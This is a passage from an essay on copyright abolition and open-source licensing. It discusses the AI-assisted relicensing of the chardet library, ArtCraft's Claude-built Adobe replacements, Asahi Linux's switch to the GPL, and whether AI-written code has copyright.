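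Abolition would cut the five years to zero, so his objection applies to it with more force. His remedy could still work if companies had to publish their source code on the day they released a program. But that would replace a ban on copying with an order to publish, which Kinsella could not accept because on his theory a company may keep its own files private. Smiers and van Schijndel, who already want the government to break up large media companies, would have less reason to refuse.

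Abolitionists can also reply, without relying on escrow, that Ines and all her users still have her program after a company copies it. Suppose ten companies would put her code into closed products after repeal. Under the GPL, perhaps seven of them would have used some other program instead, and three would have complied and published their improvements. Ines then loses the improvements from those three companies, but loses nothing when the other seven copy her code. The share of copiers who would have published improvements is like the displacement rate for sales, and is at least as hard to measure.

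Companies also share code for reasons other than licence requirements. A company with a private version of a public program has to reconcile the two whenever the public version changes, so it often saves work by sending its improvements back. Companies have contributed to the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database for decades under permissive licences, which do not require them to share their changes. Abolitionists can add that after copyright's repeal anyone could legally copy the company's program, take it apart and change it.

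Gwern expects companies to move their software onto their own servers, and the freedom to take a program apart is of little use if users never get a copy. The point about voluntary contributions is stronger, but it doesn't apply to a company that wants to replace the public version rather than keep up with it.

Both sides in this debate used to assume that rewriting a large program from scratch was expensive. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test code with little supervision, have made it much cheaper. This affects copyleft programs, whose source code is public, and also closed programs, because anyone can observe how they behave.

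### The chardet rewrite

Computers store text as numbers, and older systems matched numbers to letters in different ways. Chardet, a small library for the Python programming language, identifies the system a piece of text most likely uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL. Closed programs may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a changed version of the library must keep it under the LGPL.

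Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012. Blanchard wanted a different licence because the LGPL kept chardet, and other modules that depended on it, out of Python's standard library. He openly considered a change in 2014. In 2021 he wrote that "we don't really have a way to relicense it", because the code he had inherited was under the LGPL, according to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN.

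On 3 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. He described it as a ground-up rewrite that kept the same name and worked as a direct replacement for the old versions. He had used Claude to write it. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the process. Blanchard first produced a design document listing his requirements. He then started from an empty folder with no access to the old source files and told Claude not to base anything on code under the GPL or LGPL. The plan started with the tests that the new program had to pass, followed by the code. Blanchard reviewed and tested each part but wrote none of the code by hand. A reader of Corbet's article, citing the release notes, reported that the new version ran about thirty times faster than version 6 and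 raised accuracy on the project's tests from 88.2 to 98.1 per cent.

Pilgrim reappeared the next day to object. He wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because people who modify LGPL code must release the result under the LGPL. He said that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, since they had had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

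#### Whether it was a clean-room rewrite

A clean-room rewrite is a program that does what another program does, written by people or tools that have not seen the original code. Willison's example is the computer maker Compaq, which in 1982 recreated the basic software built into IBM's personal computer. One team studied IBM's software and wrote a specification of what it did. Another team, working only from the specification, wrote a new program. The separation works because copyright protects the wording of code but not what the code does, and engineers can't copy wording they have never seen.

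Chardet 7.0.0 does not meet this definition. Blanchard had worked on the old code for more than a decade. While it worked, Claude looked at one of the old project's files, a list of character sets and their properties. Willison thinks Anthropic very likely trained Claude on chardet, along with most other public code. Blanchard conceded that the traditional separation "did not exist here".

He argued instead that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code doesn't copy the old, and that he could show directly that his didn't. He ran the old and new code through JPlag, which universities use to catch students copying code. The new version was at most 1.29 per cent similar to the previous release and 0.64 per cent similar to version 1.1. Other releases had scored mostly between 80 and 93 per cent.

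Those figures rule out crude copying. JPlag compares the order of the elements in a program and ignores their names, so Claude could not have produced such scores by renaming things. But Corbet points out that an AI model can easily write the same program in a different style. If it had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, JPlag would find little in common, but most people would still say that the new code derived from the old. Likewise, a French edition of Bartz's novel would need her permission, although it would share almost no words with the English one. Pilgrim had made the first chardet by translating, by hand, a detector that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had written in another language.

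Similarity scores therefore can't settle the matter alone. Someone has to find specific expression from the old versions that survives in the new one. Richard Fontana, one of the lawyers who wrote the third versions of the GPL and LGPL, said in late March that, as far as he knew, nobody had done so, including Pilgrim. He saw no basis for concluding that the LGPL applied to version 7.0.0, though he stressed that he wasn't giving legal advice and said he would not have chosen the MIT licence himself. Willison also leaned towards thinking the rewrite was legitimate.

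Blanchard's long exposure to the code counts as evidence, since a court that found suspicious resemblances would want to know whether he had seen the original. But exposure isn't infringement, and someone who has read all of Bartz's novels may still write a thriller. Willison recalls a comment that a stricter rule would be absurd, because it would bar volunteers who had maintained a library for years from ever writing another that did the same job.

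Claude's training raises a harder question, which no copyright rule clearly answers. If Anthropic infringed copyright by training on chardet, Pilgrim might have a claim against it, but he wouldn't own everything Claude writes about character sets. Similarly, training on an unlicensed copy of a thriller wouldn't make every thriller the model later wrote an infringement. Pilgrim's case would be strong if Claude had memorised parts of chardet and repeated them, but the similarity scores are evidence against this.

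#### Pilgrim's loss

Pilgrim had never charged for chardet, and the old versions are still available under the LGPL. Most users got a faster program with fewer conditions. On the comparative account of harm, it is hard to find anyone who was worse off, except perhaps people who would have benefited if companies had been required to publish their changes to the new code.

His complaint makes more sense as a claim that he was wronged. He had offered his work on a condition, and his successor had used AI to escape it. An abolitionist will answer that Pilgrim had no right to impose the condition, so escaping it didn't wrong him. But part of the complaint doesn't depend on copyright. Corbet suggests that far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had published the same code as a new library with a name like "detectchar". By keeping the name, Blanchard also kept the reputation that Pilgrim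 and other contributors had built, and programmers who upgraded chardet in the usual way received a different program under different terms. A rule about names could address this even if Congress repealed copyright.

The licence had force for years. Blanchard considered changing it in 2014 and still thought he couldn't in 2021. The law had always let him write a new program that did the same job, but that would have taken a volunteer a long time. So copyleft had protected chardet partly because rewriting it took so much work, and an AI agent removed most of that work.

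Corbet wrote in March that the change would probably stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not succeed. If it stood, he expected many more people to strip licences this way, which might also weaken other kinds of software licence. He added that the death of copyleft could, ironically, be part of achieving its real goal, the end of copyright. Stallman would reply that his goal was freedom for users, and that ending copyright doesn't achieve it while companies keep their source code secret.

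### Whether AI-written code has copyright

Since Blanchard didn't write version 7.0.0 by hand, he may have had no copyright in it to license.

The best-known US case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture that he said an AI system had made on its own, naming the system as the author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025 because the statute requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. The appeals court left open whether Thaler himself could have been the author through his work on the system, because he had not raised that argument in time. The case therefore doesn't prove that nothing made with AI can have copyright, though people often cite it for that. Blanchard doesn't call Claude the author and can point to his own design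 and testing, so *Thaler* has little bearing on his position.

*AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026), a blog post by the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz, questions the popular belief that AI output has no copyright, since the cases behind it are all American. He thinks software will force an answer. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024, and an OpenAI executive put the company's own share at roughly 80 per cent. If none of that code has copyright, much of the output of one of the world's most profitable industries is in the public domain. He sees three possibilities: large amounts of software are unprotected, legislators will have to change the law, or existing law already allows enough protection.

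The Free Software Foundation Europe gives a more cautious answer. The US Copyright Office asked in 1965 whether a person or a machine had conceived and carried out the creative elements of a work, and still applied that test in a 2025 report. In a 2024 questionnaire, EU member states agreed that a work generated wholly by a language model can't have copyright, but that one made partly by a model may qualify if the human contribution was significant. Britain and Ireland are exceptions, because their statutes treat the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

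The table applies the American position to open-source licences.

| How the code came about | Who has copyright | What the GPL can do for it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | That person | Bind everyone who distributes it |
| AI wrote it, and a person rewrote or rearranged parts | That person, in those contributions | Bind people who copy those contributions |
| AI wrote it from a person's instructions | Probably nobody | Bind nobody |
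| AI closely paraphrased an existing GPL program | The first program's author, in whatever survives | Bind people who distribute the paraphrase |

Using AI to rewrite code does not remove the earlier author's copyright, even if the developer gains no copyright in the new version. If Claude had closely paraphrased Pilgrim's code, the LGPL terms would still apply, whatever instructions Blanchard gave.

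If version 7.0.0 is in the public domain, Blanchard would lose only the power to insist on a copyright notice and a disclaimer. Ines would lose much more if she had asked Claude to write her bird program and then released it under the GPL, because a company could copy Claude's code into a closed product and owe her nothing. She would have a secure claim only to the parts she wrote or reworked herself.

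A software company whose code is also mostly AI-written would lose much less, because it can keep that code secret and protect it under trade secret law. If AI-written code has no copyright, the result would resemble what Stallman predicted from the Pirate Party's plan: companies could use whatever open-source developers publish while keeping their own code secret. This could happen without Congress repealing anything, as programmers let AI write more of their code.

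### ArtCraft's replacements for Adobe's applications

AI can also weaken the protection that companies get from keeping their source code secret. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas published free, open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications normally sold by subscription. They include Photocraft for Photoshop, Filmcraft for the video editor Premiere and Printcraft for Acrobat Pro. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, Thomas built them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, partly because he was angry about Adobe's cancellation fees. The US government had sued Adobe over those fees in 2024, and in March 2026 the company agreed to a $150 million settlement while denying wrongdoing. Thomas's company, ArtCraft, sells access to AI image and video models and plans to use that income to help pay for the free programs.

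Thomas first promised to match Adobe completely within a month, but then told other programmers that the project was "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are “Not Anywhere Close”* (2026). The project's own roadmap rated it 45 per cent ready for real work and estimated that AI agents would need another 2,300 to 4,100 hours to match Adobe fully. Twenty agents working around the clock could complete those hours in five to nine days, but checking the results would take people much longer, and Thomas spoke of months.

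Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) describes the programs as fast and small. Its writer was editing a picture within a couple of minutes, but he found the colour pickers and secondary menus rough, and the page-layout program didn't recognise his fonts until he installed an update. He thought he could use that program to make a small magazine or to open old files that he would otherwise have to pay Adobe to read. By late November the company offered seventeen programs, including a spreadsheet and a word processor.

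ArtCraft openly copies Photoshop's interface. Its *PhotoCraft* page advertises the menus, shortcuts, panels and tools that users already know, and says the program can open and save Photoshop's own files. In 134 of 135 tests, a file came out exactly as it went in. Free image editors have long existed, but Rao (2026) notes in *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation* that many make people learn a different layout.

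Copyright law may do little about this. It protects Adobe's code, which outsiders can't read, but not the idea of adjusting a photograph in layers. In 1995 an American appeals court held that a spreadsheet maker could copy the menu commands of Lotus 1-2-3, a rival program, because they were a method of operation. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case, so the ruling stands but doesn't bind the whole country. Adobe could still have claims over copied icons, patented features or breaches of customer terms that forbid reverse engineering. Tedium describes Thomas's methods as clean-room techniques. He has an easier case than Blanchard in one way, because Claude is much less likely to have seen Adobe's current source code than chardet's.

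Something close to abolition already exists for software functions, and ArtCraft is an early test of it. If many customers cancel their subscriptions, Adobe will be worse off even though nobody copied its code, just as a bookshop is worse off when a second one opens across the road. Defenders of copyright can ask who would have paid to develop the first version of Photoshop if rivals could have matched it in a few weeks. But current law already allows rivals to do that, so the question is a reason to keep copyright in code only if copyright is extended to cover what code does.

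The case also bears on Stallman's objection, because free-software developers may no longer need a company's source code if AI can rebuild its program from the outside. But so far AI has helped them less than it has helped people who copy free software. Blanchard's version of chardet could replace the old one at once, whereas ArtCraft rated its programs less than half ready. Much of that difference must come from size, because Photoshop does far more than chardet. But an agent that can read a program's source code or tests also has an easier job than one that can only watch the program run.

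Adobe might even gain from ArtCraft's work. If the code is wholly AI-written and has no copyright in the United States, Adobe could copy any clever part into Photoshop without publishing anything in return, whatever licence ArtCraft had chosen.

### Asahi Linux moves to the GPL

Asahi Linux is a volunteer project that makes the Linux operating system run on Apple's newer Macs. Its members have to work out how Apple's chips behave without Apple's documentation. For years they published most of their own code under the MIT licence so that other free operating systems, such as OpenBSD, could use it. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026), published in November, announced that future code would appear only under copyleft licences.

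The statement, which Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes at length, describes several attempts to take over the project's work, replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple machines. In some extreme cases, it says, people copied unfinished features from developers' personal copies of the code and published them without credit. In others, they had "lazily rewritten" the code with a language model to hide where it came from. The project added that the MIT licence "explicitly allows this". This is the project's own account of its rivals and does not include their response.

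The account of the MIT licence is only partly right, because the licence requires people to keep the copyright notice. Anyone who published Asahi's code without credit probably broke that condition, and the project could have complained of infringement. A lazy rewrite, like a translation, probably still contains protected expression, so the notice requirement would apply to it too. In these extreme cases, the GPL adds little to what the project could already do.

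The GPL does help against people who would have credited Asahi but kept their source closed. A company that sells its own version of Asahi will now have to publish its changes. *It's FOSS*, the news site that Slashdot quotes, adds that copying is easier to spot when the source has to be public. But a company willing to hide its copying may hide its source too. The GPL would also do nothing against a rewrite as thorough as Blanchard's, because nobody needs Asahi's permission under either licence if no protected expression survives.

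The change burdens people who did nothing wrong. OpenBSD, whose developers prefer permissive licences, relies on Asahi's m1n1, a program that starts up the Mac before the operating system loads. They can generally keep using the versions they received under the MIT licence, but later ones will come with copyleft conditions, and critics on the BSD side have objected. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) compares the move to that of Wine, a program for running Windows software on other systems, which switched from the MIT licence to the LGPL in 2002 over similar fears about closed versions.

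Asahi's code would have no such protection after repeal. The copied features were unfinished and public, so the developers' easiest defence would be to work in private and publish later, or not at all. That fits the prediction that abolition would make software more secretive. The case also shows that copying can discourage people who never expected to sell anything, since the developers kept writing code but stopped giving it away on their most generous terms.

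Asahi also forbids AI-written contributions. Whatever its reasons, the policy now has a legal benefit, because people wrote the code and so hold the copyright that the GPL depends on.

### Code as training data

Asahi also blames the "insatiable appetite" of AI companies for good training data. The GPL may not stop these companies from training on GPL code either, because its conditions bind people who need permission, and a company that can rely on fair use for its training copies doesn't need any.

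In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in *Doe v. GitHub*. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code, and in 2021 it introduced Copilot, a coding assistant that relied on an OpenAI model trained on public code. The programmers' licences, whether copyleft or permissive, required anyone who copied their code to keep the author's name and the licence text. The plaintiffs said that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without either.

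The programmers who sued over Copilot relied on the statute against removing copyright notices, which the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet also used against OpenAI, and on the claim that the companies behind Copilot had breached the open-source licences as contracts. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement, so the case has not depended on fair use. In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar, of the federal court in northern California, dismissed the claim about notices. He held that the statute applies only to identical copies and that the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced such copies of their code. He let the claim for breach of the licences proceed.

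Other judges have read the statute differently, so Tigar let the programmers appeal immediately. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed to decide whether a copy has to be identical, and the rest of the case went on hold until it ruled. The answer matters to projects such as Asahi. If only identical copies count, someone who has a language model reword a program and removes the credits will usually not violate that statute, though the author may still be able to sue for infringement.

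If Congress repealed copyright, only the contract claim would be left, and it would work mainly against GitHub, which programmers deal with directly.
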